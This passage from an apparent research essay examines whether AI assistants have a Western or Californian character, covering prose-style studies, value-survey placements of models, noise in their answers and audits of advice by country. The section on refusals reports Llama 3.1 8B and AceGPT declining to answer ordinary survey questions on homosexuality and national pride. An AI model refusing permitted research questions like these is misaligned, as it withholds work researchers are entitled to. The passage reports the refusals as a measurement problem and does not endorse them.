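The default style is also a poor match for ordinary American prose. Reinhart and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second set of texts, all from a large collection of contemporary American English. Programs trained on one set to tell a given model from human authors were typically right 93 to 98 per cent of the time on the other. The programs would have had much more trouble if tuned models wrote like Americans. In its grammar, at least, the default voice is somewhat like the survey answers that fall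 outside every country's range.

Later studies describe a similar style, which is far from chatty. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with models had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote alone, 14 per cent more nouns and 33 per cent more adjectives. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports a smaller vocabulary and more repeated phrases. In its larger collections, "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the models' writing and 870 times in the human writing.

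Word lists like these go out of date quickly. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025. A developer that knows readers mock "tapestry" can also train a model to stop using the word without changing the grammar around it.

### American English and the word "delve"

Spelling and vocabulary point toward the United States. Nayeem and Rafiei asked ten models to answer questions in about 50 words and classified each answer as American or British. They looked up every run of two to five words in American and British books. A run four times as common in the American books has a weight of (4 − 1)/(4 + 1), or 0.6, and adds log₂(4) × 0.6, or 1.2, to the American total. Runs equally common in both sets of books add nothing, and runs containing a known variant such as "color" count for more. Each answer is labeled with the variety that has the higher total.

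The table gives the percentage of answers to informal questions that were in American English, first when the prompt asked for English and then when it asked for British English.

| Model and developer's country | English | British English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (US) | 77.0 | 34.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (US) | 73.3 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 73.3 | 40.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B (France) | 72.3 | 38.7 |
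| StableLM 2 1.6B (UK) | 73.3 | 67.0 |

The developer's country made almost no difference to the default. Even the British model wrote mostly American English, and asking it for British English barely changed that, perhaps because the model is so small. Its tokeniser also splits the tested words exactly as GPT-4's does. The figures in the last column may be somewhat too high, since the method labelled roughly one in ten BBC news passages as American, and short answers give it less text to classify.

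Post-training probably strengthens this default. Nayeem and Rafiei examined words with distinct British and American forms in 21 public post-training datasets and found that 76 per cent were American, rising to 87 per cent in the data on safety preferences. They also used models' probabilities to measure how unexpected a British form was compared with its American equivalent in the same sentence. In all five model families they compared, the gap was wider in the tuned model than in the base model.

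One well-known habit in the assistant's prose may not come from American English. Research by linguists such as Tom Juzek suggests that ChatGPT overuses semi-formal words with a corporate or academic sound, including "delve", according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*. A popular explanation is that AI companies hired raters in African countries such as Nigeria, where formal English supposedly uses "delve" more freely than American or British English does.

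The explanation fits the finding that tuning introduces the odd vocabulary, but it fits other details badly. "Camaraderie", "tapestry" and "palpable" sound more like overwritten fiction than business letters from any country. The two largest groups among InstructGPT's surveyed contractors were Filipino and Bangladeshi. Tuning also includes example conversations, whose authors could have introduced the words before any rater saw them.

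A small experiment could settle part of the question by having raters in Lagos, Manila and Chicago choose between pairs of answers that differ only in using "delve into" or "look at". Even a slight preference might be enough to shape a model's word choice, because preference training can strongly amplify a majority's preference.

### One request in three registers

Suppose a user's cousin has asked for a loan, and the user asks the assistant what to do. The three replies in the table are invented, and all give the same advice: lend only what you can spare, and write down the repayment date. Italics mark the features that differ.

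| Register | Reply |
|---|---|
| Default assistant | "*It's completely understandable to feel torn.* Consider lending only an amount you can comfortably afford to lose, and put the repayment date in writing, *protecting* both your *finances and your relationship*. Setting clear *expectations* is a way of *honoring* your own *boundaries*. *Would you like help drafting a message?*" |
| Informal British | "*Only lend him* what you can do without, because *you might not see it again*. Text him the date he's paying you back, *so there's no row about it at Christmas*." |
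| Formal and impersonal | "*It is advisable* to lend only such an amount as you can spare. The date of repayment *should be recorded* in writing, *so that no misunderstanding arises in the family*." |

The default reply has a participial clause ("protecting"), a pair of nouns joined by "and", and two abstract nouns in its third sentence, all of which the grammar studies would predict. "Honoring" has the American spelling. The sympathetic opening and the mention of boundaries are in the language of counselling. Both are common complaints about chatbots, but the 66 features do not measure them or the closing offer of help.

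The British reply uses imperatives and short verbs, and mentions a particular occasion. The formal reply avoids "I" and uses an agentless passive, which GPT-4o uses about half as often as people do.

The two replies give the same advice but reflect slightly different worldviews. The default reply emphasizes the user's boundaries, while the formal one emphasizes the peace of the family. A model that changed only its register would still talk about boundaries, but in more formal words, which is roughly what Barkin's friend received in Indonesian. In practice, changing the register often changes the values somewhat too, because people who use the same register tend to share values as well as grammar.

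### Similar characters from different companies

If Claude's character came only from Anthropic's choices, other companies' assistants should be quite different. Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, compared nine models from early 2026, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 Fast, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the French model Ministral. They repeatedly offered each model two traits from a list of 144, such as "poetic" and "methodical", and told it to adopt one without saying which. Another model read the reply and judged which trait it showed. After 10,256 rounds per model, the researchers ranked the traits with Elo scores, which rate chess players by whom they beat.

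The nine models' rankings were similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.76 between two models and a lowest of 0.64. Traits such as systematic, methodical and analytical ranked high for all nine, while foolish and sycophantic were in every model's bottom fifteen. The rankings differed most for traits in the middle, such as poetic, contemplative and playful.

Claude and GPT-5.1 were the closest pair, with a correlation of 0.91. GPT-5.1's correlation with OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o was only 0.83. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, "poetic" fell from 29th to 124th and "patient" rose from 79th to 17th, while "enthusiastic" and "idealistic" also dropped sharply. The two models probably share a base model, so most of the change must have come from later training.

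This agreement is less impressive because the study has no human comparison. Most office workers in Seoul or São Paulo would also rather appear methodical than foolish in front of a customer. The rankings may also depend on the single model used as the judge, GLM-4.5 Air. And having to pick one of two traits is different from answering an ordinary question.

Krishna and colleagues suggest several causes for the convergence, including similar training text, overlapping pools of raters and similar safety rules. The study included Chinese and French models, so a shared Californian workplace cannot be the direct cause. It could still be an indirect cause if the Chinese and French developers trained their models on text from American chatbots.

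Models with similar characters can still have recognisably different styles. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that reviews by six models formed separate clusters even when the models were imitating human reviewers. Scientific American describes such habits as idiolects, a linguistic term for one person's way of using a language. Reinhart and colleagues could also usually tell GPT-4o from tuned Llama 3. Statistical programs can pick out small, consistent differences that most users would never notice.

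### The spoken voice of GPT-4o

Users' most explicit complaints about a West Coast voice have been about the assistant's speech. After OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o's new voice mode in May 2024, the game designer Giuseppe Navarria objected to "that annoying American vocal fry", a low, creaky way of speaking. Another commentator, Bart Stewart, called it "hideous West Coast vocal fry". In a later post on OpenAI's forum, *New voice affectations on ChatGPT app for Andriod (Advanced Voice Mode)*, a user complained of vocal fry, a rising pitch at the ends of statements, and a "YouTube accent".

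The voice could also sound foreign in other languages. In *Advanced Audio*, an Austrian user of the same forum complained that ChatGPT had stopped speaking German dialects and now used an "overly cheerful, sanitized standard German", with random chuckles. The cheerful manner had apparently carried over into German.

These complaints come from a handful of people, and vocal fry is common well beyond the West Coast. A company can also choose a voice directly, unlike a prose style. OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) says that more than 400 actors applied in 2023 and that the casting team shortlisted 14, from whom OpenAI picked five. It wanted voices that would appeal to audiences around the world and sound warm, charismatic and trustworthy. The five actors flew to San Francisco to record.

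OpenAI withdrew one of the five voices, Sky, after the actress Scarlett Johansson raised concerns about it. Many listeners thought it resembled her performance as an AI in the film *Her*, though OpenAI said it was another actress's natural voice.

The casting criteria describe a manner more than an accent. A warm, charismatic voice that seems simply pleasant to someone in San Francisco may sound like an American salesperson to someone in Vienna. Researchers could test whether the voice is recognisably Californian by asking listeners from several American regions to guess where the speaker grew up.

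### How well the Californian label fits

The written evidence supports the label "American" better than "Californian". Models prefer American spelling and vocabulary regardless of where their developers are based, but those forms are used across the whole country. Among the findings about character, Assadi's anecdotes are the closest to evidence of a specific region, but most of them could also describe Seattle or Boston.

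Claude's survey answers are closer to Germany's than to America's, but this is weak evidence against a Californian worldview, because liberal professionals in Berkeley may well agree with Germans more often than with Texans. The style of its advice is stronger evidence against a Californian voice. People who complain about that voice usually mean one that is too warm and eager, and in English Claude leans toward rigour more than warmth. The trait rankings also fit the complaint poorly, since GPT-5.1 is less enthusiastic and idealistic than GPT-4o was.

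The Bay Area has engineers as well as therapists, so a methodical assistant could be called Californian as easily as a gushing one. But a label that broad is nearly impossible to refute unless its defenders specify in advance which combination of traits is common in the Bay Area and rare among graduates elsewhere. Until someone measures that, "an educated, secular professional who writes formal American English" describes the assistant's character at least as well, without specifying where that person lives.

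## Where models fall on surveys of human values

Surveys of national values can test the broad claim that models are Western, but they can't show which city an assistant seems to come from. Researchers usually test the claim by treating a model as one more country on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. Tao, Viberg and colleagues did this for OpenAI's models in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), and extended the work to GPT-4o in 2024. Several later studies follow their procedure.

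### From ten answers to a point on the map

The map is based on ten questions. Interviewers ask about God, trust and homosexuality, and also how justifiable abortion is, how happy people are, how proud they are of their nationality, whether more respect for authority would be a good thing, and whether they have signed a petition. In the last two, people choose the most important aims for their country from a list of four, and the most important qualities for children to learn from a list of eleven.

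Tao and colleagues used survey answers from 393,536 people in 112 countries and territories, collected between 2005 and 2022. Because the questions use different scales, they first standardised each answer by subtracting the average for all respondents and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread. In an invented example, if the average rating for homosexuality is 4.5 out of 10 and the standard deviation is 3.5, a rating of 10 becomes (10 − 4.5)/3.5, or about 1.6.

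Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the ten standardised answers that varies most from person to person, and a second weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. A rotation adjusts the weights so that each question counts mainly toward one of the two resulting axes. A question's loading shows how closely it is tied to an axis. *Measuring the Machine* reports, for instance, a loading of 0.58 for *homosexuality* on the self-expression axis and 0.61 for *abortion* on the secular axis.

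Each person now has two scores, PC1 and PC2. Tao and colleagues stretched and shifted them to match the published map:

x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

Someone who scores 1 on the first component and 0 on the second is therefore at (2.19, −0.01). A higher x means more self-expression, and a higher y means more secular values. A country's position is the average of its people's positions. Five countries had no usable answers to at least one question, which left 107 countries.

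The same calculation turns a model's ten answers into a point, using the averages and weights from the human data. The model's cultural distance from a country is the straight-line distance between their points. The two axes capture only 39 per cent of the variation among individuals, so a model can have the same point as Finland and still disagree with Finns about many things.

### OpenAI's models and the average human

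Tao and colleagues began each prompt with "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question" or one of nine other wordings, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen", and averaged the results. The table shows the nearest and farthest countries for four of the models.

| Model and version | Nearest country | Farthest country | Average distance from all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
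| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | Sweden, 0.24 | Jordan, 5.14 | 3.35 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Australia, 0.86 | Jordan, 4.19 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | Netherlands, 0.21 | Jordan, 4.34 | 2.71 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Finland, 0.20 | Jordan, 4.10 | 2.42 |

The fifth model, GPT-3, had an average distance of 2.39, though Tao and colleagues could test only one wording before OpenAI withdrew the model. All five models leaned toward self-expression. They differed more on the secular axis, with no trend over time.

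The instruction makes this result harder to interpret, because two different faults could produce the same lean toward the West. Taken literally, the instruction asks for the answers of an average human, so a model that followed it perfectly would land near the middle of the map rather than near Finland. GPT-4o may have given its default answers despite the instruction, or it may have followed it using a mistaken picture of the average person.

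Models newer than OpenAI's chatbots of 2023 and 2024 also lean Western. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found a Western-leaning default in GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. When Google's Gemma 4 31B answered as a "typical human" in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026), its answers placed it among the Catholic countries of Europe. The same study tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on World Values Survey questions outside the original ten. With the usual prompting methods, their answers were fairly close to those of people in Britain and much further from those of people in countries such as Ghana.

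### A broader survey in 2023

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Which Humans?*, using far more questions, two months before Tao and colleagues first posted their results. They gave the World Values Survey questionnaire to an OpenAI model, which they call only "GPT", and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. After cleaning the data, they compared 262 variables with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations.

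GPT's survey answers most resembled those of people in the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group of countries that included Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the countries whose answers differed most from GPT's.

Atari and colleagues also measured how closely GPT's answers matched each country's average, and compared this with an existing measure of the country's cultural distance from the United States. Across 49 nations the correlation was −0.70, so the match got worse as the distance from America grew. This is good evidence that GPT leans Western, but poor evidence that the lean is specifically American, because the match correlated more strongly, at 0.85, with both national income per head and the United Nations' index of human development. A model that resembled rich countries in general would produce much the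 same pattern.

Some results also support the claim that models hold positions no human population holds. When Atari and colleagues reduced the answers to 20 principal components, GPT's nearest neighbours were Western countries. It resembled them on the first two components but was an outlier on the third and fourth.

One of their tests, which did not involve values, was to choose which two of three things belong together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. People in Western countries tend to choose by category, pairing hair with beard, rather than by use, pairing hair with shampoo. GPT chose by category about as often as people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. This makes it less likely that the survey result only reflects how models handle rating scales.

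Atari later told MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, that the team got largely the same results when it repeated the analysis with newer models and with the questions in Spanish. The interview gives no figures for these repeats.

### Twelve models and their noise

The most thorough check on the map method is Nguyen and Ahmad's August 2026 study. They calibrated the map with 88 countries with complete data and tested twelve models in English. For each question, they used each of Tao and colleagues' ten wordings in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone, making 30 prompts. The table shows the models' positions in the neutral tone. The last column counts the questions on which a model's answers were too noisy by the test described below.

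| Model | Self-expression (x) | Secular values (y) | Noisy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (China) | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (China) | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
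| Qwen 2.5 7B (China) | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi-6B (China) | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not placed | not placed | 4 of 8 |
| AceGPT-7B (Arabic) | not placed | not placed | 4 of 9 |

All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were on the self-expression half of the map, including the four Chinese ones. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) came to a similar conclusion about Chinese models. But Uruguay and several other Latin American countries are also in that half, so being there is not enough to make a model Western.

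The models shared a lean toward self-expression, but their scores on the secular axis, which covers attitudes to religion, authority and nation, varied widely. Even three sizes of Qwen 2.5, all from one developer, ranged from −0.60 to 3.96.

Nguyen and Ahmad also calculated their coordinates differently from Tao and colleagues. They ran the principal component analysis on national averages, whereas Tao and colleagues ran it on individuals and then averaged by country. National averages vary less than individuals do. If the standard deviation in the earlier invented example were 2.2 for countries, a rating of 10 would count as 2.5 instead of 1.6. This may partly explain why GPT-4o mini is as far out as 6.05.

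**Measuring the noise.** A model's answer to a survey question can vary for reasons that have nothing to do with culture. Nguyen and Ahmad separated two of them. They asked each question ten times with the same prompt and took the standard deviation of the answers, σ_seed, which measures random variation in sampling. The standard deviation across the 30 differently worded prompts, σ_prompt, measures sensitivity to wording. They compared both with σ_culture, the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers:

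noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

In an invented example, twelve models answer on a scale of 1 to 10 whether children should obey their parents. One model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 when the prompt is repeated and 0.6 when it is reworded. The twelve models' average answers have a standard deviation of 0.8. The noise is therefore about 1.4 times the typical difference between models ((0.5 + 0.6)/0.8), so one round of questions could not reliably distinguish this model from the others.

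The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 cases where Nguyen and Ahmad could calculate it, or 42 per cent. The worst case was AceGPT on abortion, at 5.56. The questions on abortion and national aims were the noisiest for the typical model, and the question on children's qualities was the least noisy. Large, well-known models could also be unreliable. GPT-4o had three times as many noisy questions as GPT-4o mini.

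The threshold is strict because Nguyen and Ahmad added the two kinds of noise, even though independent sources of noise partly cancel. Combining them with the usual formula, the square root of the sum of squares, would bring the invented example down to 0.98, just under the threshold. However, the settings for Claude Sonnet 4.6 allowed no random variation, so its figures understate its noise.

More important for the claim that models lean Western, the "signal" here is the difference between models. If every model rated abortion at 9 or 10 while people in some country averaged 3, the gap between the models and the people would be obvious. But the models would differ so little from one another that even slight noise would give a high ratio of noise to signal. The 42 per cent figure therefore undermines statements such as "GPT-4o is more secular than Mistral" much more than it undermines "both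 are far from Jordan".

A low ratio does not prove that an answer is meaningful, because a model that always chose the same number regardless of the question would look perfectly steady. Qwen 2.5 3B never exceeded the threshold, yet its secular score was too high to fit on the chart.

Changing the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units, the most of any model, and Qwen 2.5 3B by only 0.11. On average, friendly and combative prompts both pushed the models further toward self-expression and secular values.

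### How refusals distort the map

Two of the twelve models could not be given a position because they did not answer every question. Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 prompts, and AceGPT refused to rate national pride. The result that every model leans toward self-expression therefore covers only the other ten.

Models most often refuse questions on contested subjects, which developers train them to handle carefully and on which countries differ most. Losing the question about homosexuality therefore removes much more information from the self-expression axis than losing a question on which the whole world agrees.

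Any substitute for an answer that a model refused to give distorts its survey results. As an illustration, Nguyen and Ahmad gave AceGPT, a model trained for Arabic speakers, the midpoint of the scale for the question it had refused to answer. This placed the model near East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country nearby. They do not endorse that placement because it depends partly on an answer they made up.

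Rewording a survey question to avoid refusals can make the answers less consistent. AceGPT often refused to answer the standard question about the importance of God, so Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" instead. This version produced more answers, but its median noise-to-signal ratio across the models was 1.45, the highest of the ten questions. The ratio fell to 0.95 when they returned to the original wording.

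A model that refuses a survey question may still answer it when randomness is switched on. Under that setting, Llama 3.1 8B rated homosexuality in three out of ten attempts, and AceGPT rated national pride in five. Tao and colleagues met a similar problem on a smaller scale. GPT-3.5 Turbo, told to answer as a Libyan, refused the question about homosexuality in all ten wordings, so they had to leave Libya out of that part of the analysis.

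### When the answer format matters more than the country

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the options or asked for the text of an option instead of its number, changes that should matter even less than tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

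They found the same instability in a task that never mentioned values. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist, and the models rated their preference between the versions. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the preferences on three of the six cultural contrasts.

Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving people in different countries, and it appeared to value the lives of some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues later found a similar ranking when they offered four options, each of which favoured one country over another. When they added a neutral fifth option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

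Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the format created the preference. That is reasonable, but a neutral option can also hide a preference. GPT-4o may have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable answer about human lives and still lean one way when it has to choose. The two formats show how the model behaves in different situations. A user who asks whether to move away from her parents usually wants a recommendation, so her question is closer to the forced choice.

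Khan and colleagues also tested whether a model's position on one aspect of culture predicts its position on others. They used the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of culture, which include individualism and attitude to uncertainty. For both countries and models, groupings based on only one or two dimensions matched those based on all six little better than chance. A model's answers about homosexuality therefore may not predict its answers about parental authority.

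Some of this instability may be avoidable. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that simple prompting strategies made models' judgements less sensitive to wording, on both 144 moral scenarios rated by Americans and beliefs about family and gender from 32 countries. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods in advance, as many social scientists do, so that they cannot choose the format that gives the most interesting result. They do not call cultural surveys of models invalid.

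### What a model believes about other people

A model's own survey answers may be Western while its estimates of other people's answers are accurate, just as a Dane can hold very Danish values and still know a lot about Egypt. A model may also give answers that aren't Western and estimate other people's answers poorly, so evidence about a model's own answers is not evidence about the accuracy of its estimates, or vice versa.

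In Atari and colleagues' study, GPT's responses on the 262 survey variables appear to be its own answers. In a separate task, the researchers asked it to estimate other people's answers by listing ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly offered personal traits and pursuits, as Westerners tend to, whereas people in many other societies would mention their family and social roles. Its estimate therefore seems to be wrong about much of the world.

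In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), Aliah Zewail, Mohammad Atari and two colleagues asked GPT models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire on moral values. Dolan (2026) describes the method in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*. The human answers came from 90,802 people, who rated statements from 1 to 5 on six values: care, equality, proportionality (fair reward for merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each question ten times and ran similar tests on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini Pro.

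The models overestimated how much people in the United States, Canada and Australia care about moral values overall, and underestimated it for people in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They also underestimated concern for purity and equality in most countries, especially less Western ones. The errors were largest in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

Language does not seem to explain this. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, using translations into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and questioned the models in those languages too. The models still underestimated the values of non-Western populations.

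Part of the gap may come from how people use rating scales. In some countries, respondents agree more readily with almost any statement. A model that did not account for this habit would underestimate their ratings of every value, even if it correctly identified which ones mattered most to them. The main survey was also online, so it probably reached the more educated and better connected people in poorer countries. Neither point makes it safe to replace real respondents with the models' estimates, which the study warns against.

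The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may give better estimates. The title of *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) suggests a more favourable result, at least on differences between countries. Its prompts are also a good example of how to ask for an estimate, because they make clear that the question is about a population's views rather than the model's own. One prompt describes adults living in Argentina in 2017 and asks for the probability that a member of this population would choose each of the ten ratings for homosexuality.

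Tao and colleagues used two instructions that fall between the two kinds of question. One was "You are an average human being." The other told a model to answer as someone born and living in a given country, and for most countries this brought its answers closer to those of people there. A closer match could mean that the model had taken on a different outlook or that it was good at guessing how people there would answer.

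### Claude's two answers on homosexuality

The same distinction helps explain an apparent contradiction in Claude's results. In Pourdavood's survey, Claude Sonnet 4 rated the justifiability of homosexuality at 10, the top of the scale, every time. In Nguyen and Ahmad's survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rating in response to 25 of the 29 rewordings of the first prompt.

The second result is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems, because it counts departures from a single reference prompt, the neutral "You are an average human being". If that prompt produced an unusual rating, the 25 prompts that differed from it could all have agreed with one another. For example, if five prompts gave one rating and 25 gave a rating three points higher, the standard deviation would be about 1.1, close to the 1.23 that Nguyen and Ahmad report.

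The two studies used different versions of Claude, and Anthropic may have changed something relevant between those versions. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered Pourdavood's survey in much the same way as Sonnet 4.

The instructions differed more. Pourdavood asked for Claude's own view, whereas Nguyen and Ahmad told Claude in almost every prompt that it was a human being, a person or an individual, and often an "average" or "typical" one. National averages on this question run from about 1 to 9, so a model that follows the instruction to be an "average human being" should give a rating somewhere in the middle. "A person" or "a world citizen" could reasonably have a different view. Some of the variation may therefore arise because Claude gave sensible answers to slightly different questions.

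GPT-4o answered 10 every time, which made it perfectly reliable by the noise-to-signal test but plainly wrong about the average human. The more consistent model seems to have followed the instruction less well in this case.

The most likely explanation is that Claude gives the same answer each time when it speaks as the assistant but varies its answer when it plays a human respondent. Nobody has yet tested this properly, because the model version and the instruction changed together. Giving both instructions to both versions would settle it. A third condition could specify no identity, as *Made-in China, Thinking in America* does in its baseline prompts.

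### A direction without exact coordinates

Models leaned toward self-expression whether they were asked ten questions, Pourdavood's 55 or Atari and colleagues' 262. The lean appeared in models from the United States, Europe and China over three years of rapid change. Noise in individual answers could produce this pattern only if it pushed nearly all of these models the same way, and changing the tone of the prompts tended to make the lean stronger. This part of the claim that models are Western is well supported, at least for English questionnaires.

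Rankings of the countries closest to a model cannot show whether models are American or more generally Western, because each study used different questions, models and methods. Tao and colleagues put GPT-4o 0.20 units from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, a difference far too small to be meaningful when a change of tone can move a model by whole units. The model in Atari and colleagues' study was closest to the United States and Uruguay, and the one in Pourdavood's was closest to Germany. The secular axis might have separated American values from more generally Western ones, but models differ most on that axis.

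Comparisons with national averages cannot show on their own that models fall outside the human range. The lack of variety in models' answers is a more solid finding. Abels and colleagues sampled 2,000 answers from Gemma 4 for each of several prompts, and many landed on exactly the same points of the map, while people within a single country were scattered widely across it. Adjusting the coordinates would not remove this difference.

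Researchers would have to publish a region of the map for each model, instead of a point, to claim more than the direction in which a model leans. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend this, and also advise against drawing cultural conclusions from any question whose noise-to-signal ratio is above 1. Following that advice would mean discarding at least four of the map's ten questions for eight of the twelve models in their panel.

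## How advice changes with the user's country and language

People are more likely to ask a chatbot whether to leave an unhappy marriage than to ask it to rate divorce from 1 to 10, and good advice may depend on where they live. Several researchers have therefore tested models by changing the country a user mentions or the language of the question.

### An audit of 840 answers

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, a woman's husband and both families expect her to give up her career after six months of marriage. Others concern an arranged marriage, ageing parents, a manager's bad decision and a family that objects to therapy. Each ends with "What should I do?"

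The April 2026 audit covered ten countries. The American version of each dilemma was in English and named no country. Each of the other countries had three versions: one in the local language, one in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and one in English with that sentence. Three models answered all 28 versions of each dilemma, giving 840 answers. Jeripity Venkata counts seven languages, but the list of countries includes nine languages.

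Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting the family or group first) to 5 (strongly individualist), with 3 as balanced. Jeripity Venkata averaged the two scores and calculated the gap by subtracting a figure for the user's country, based on the World Values Survey and converted to the same scale. For example, the Indian figure for the arranged marriage is 2.39, so if the scores for an answer to an Indian user averaged 4, the gap would be +1.61.

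On average, the advice was more individualist than the survey figures, with a gap of +0.76. The gap was +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. The table gives the average scores for each country. Where the audit doesn't state a country's gap, the last column is the average score minus the average survey figure.

| Country | Local language | Local language, country named | English, country named | Gap |
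|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria (all in English) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 | +1.85 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 | +1.16 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 | +0.89 |
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 | +0.68 |
| United States | 4.23 | – | – | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 | +0.17 |
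| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 | −0.43 |

The gap is largest for Nigeria, but Russia, China and Brazil all have larger gaps than India, and the American gap is nearly as large as India's. Jeripity Venkata is therefore only partly right to conclude that the gap is largest for Nigeria and India, the two most collectivist countries in the audit. The models gave Indian users the least individualist advice, close to the balanced score of 3.

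### Testing the survey figures

The gaps are only as reliable as the survey figures they are based on. Jeripity Venkata matched each dilemma to one survey question, but most of the question numbers refer to questions on other subjects in the World Values Survey questionnaire for the relevant wave.

| Dilemmas | Subject according to the audit | Subject in the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Wife's career | Gender roles (Q75) | Confidence in universities |
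| Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage | Divorce (Q45) | Whether more respect for authority would be good |
| Parents' choice of degree, manager, doctor | Deference to authority (Q71) | Confidence in the government |
| Eldest child moving abroad, reporting a relative | Obedience (Q31) | Whether men make better business executives |
| Therapy, religious event | Religion (Q6) | Importance of religion |

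IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), a catalogue entry for the same wave, uses the same numbering, with obedience as question 17 and divorce as question 185.

The audit's error seems to go beyond printing the wrong numbers beside the right data. Its figures for gender roles would make Germans more traditional than Russians, and its figures for divorce would make them more disapproving than South Koreans. Its "deference to authority" scores, 1.00 for China and 5.00 for Mexico, make more sense as confidence in the government.

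This undermines the audit's findings about particular subjects. The largest gap it reports, +1.85, is for the wife's career, but the audit apparently calculated that gap by comparing marital advice with trust in universities. Jeripity Venkata reads the gap of −0.26 for the dilemma about the manager as a sign that models are more deferential at work than at home, but the comparison behind that gap apparently uses confidence in the government.

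Converting the survey results to a five-point scale causes another problem. Jeripity Venkata describes 1 and 5 as the ends of each survey question's own scale, but a national average can reach an end only if everyone gives the answer at that end. More likely, 1 marks the lowest-scoring country and 5 the highest. A survey score of 5 would then mean "more individualist than any other country", while a 5 from the AI judges means "strongly individualist", so the difference between the two scores would have no clear meaning.

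The conversion also helps explain the reversal for Japan, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes of a hierarchical, group-minded country. Japan's survey figure is 5.00, the maximum, on four of the ten dilemmas, so the gap on those four can only be zero or negative. If every answer to Japanese users had scored 3.68, the average for those answers, the other six dilemmas would together have shown a slight individualist lean.

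The scores don't depend on the survey. Outside India, every average in the table is at least 3.5. DeepSeek-V3 also rated how strongly each answer favoured personal autonomy. Claude and GPT-5.4 averaged about 4.6 out of 5, and Gemini averaged 4.4. All three models usually built their advice around the user's own choice.

The dilemmas encourage this, however, because most of the users have already said what they want. The student hates the degree and is failing it, and the anxious person has a doctor's recommendation to see a therapist. Many aunts in Lagos would also support the therapy. A better test would compare the models' advice with advice from people in each country on the same dilemmas, scored by judges who did not know whether a person or a model had written it.

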